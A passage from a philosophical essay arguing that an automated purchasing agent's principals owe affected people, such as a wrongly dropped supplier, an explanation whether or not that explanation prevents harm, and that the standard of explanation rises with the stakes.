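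The losing bidder's case is harder to handle this way. If the purchasing agent wrongly drops a supplier, the checking software might detect the error within an hour, restore her contract and pay for her lost time. She would have lost nothing, but she could still ask why it happened. If nobody could tell her, the company would seem to have failed her in a small way, just as Sparrow thought an army would fail the relatives of the dead far more seriously. Correcting the error faster wouldn't remedy that failure. Answerability is a ground here because the company owes her an account whether or not giving one prevents any harm.

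She probably wants the reason partly because it would help her avoid being dropped again, and for an order of paper that may be nearly her only motive. That explanation is much less plausible when a patient asks why she didn't get the last intensive care bed, or when a widow asks about her husband's death, because neither can use the answer to avoid the harm she is asking about.

This ground does vary with the stakes, since the patient is owed a fuller explanation than the losing bidder. Higher stakes raise the standard the explanation has to meet, much as Drane's standard of competence rose with the danger of a patient's choice. But for each kind of decision, the agent and the people behind it either meet that standard or don't, so an agent whose explanations were better than required would not have earned a higher spending limit.
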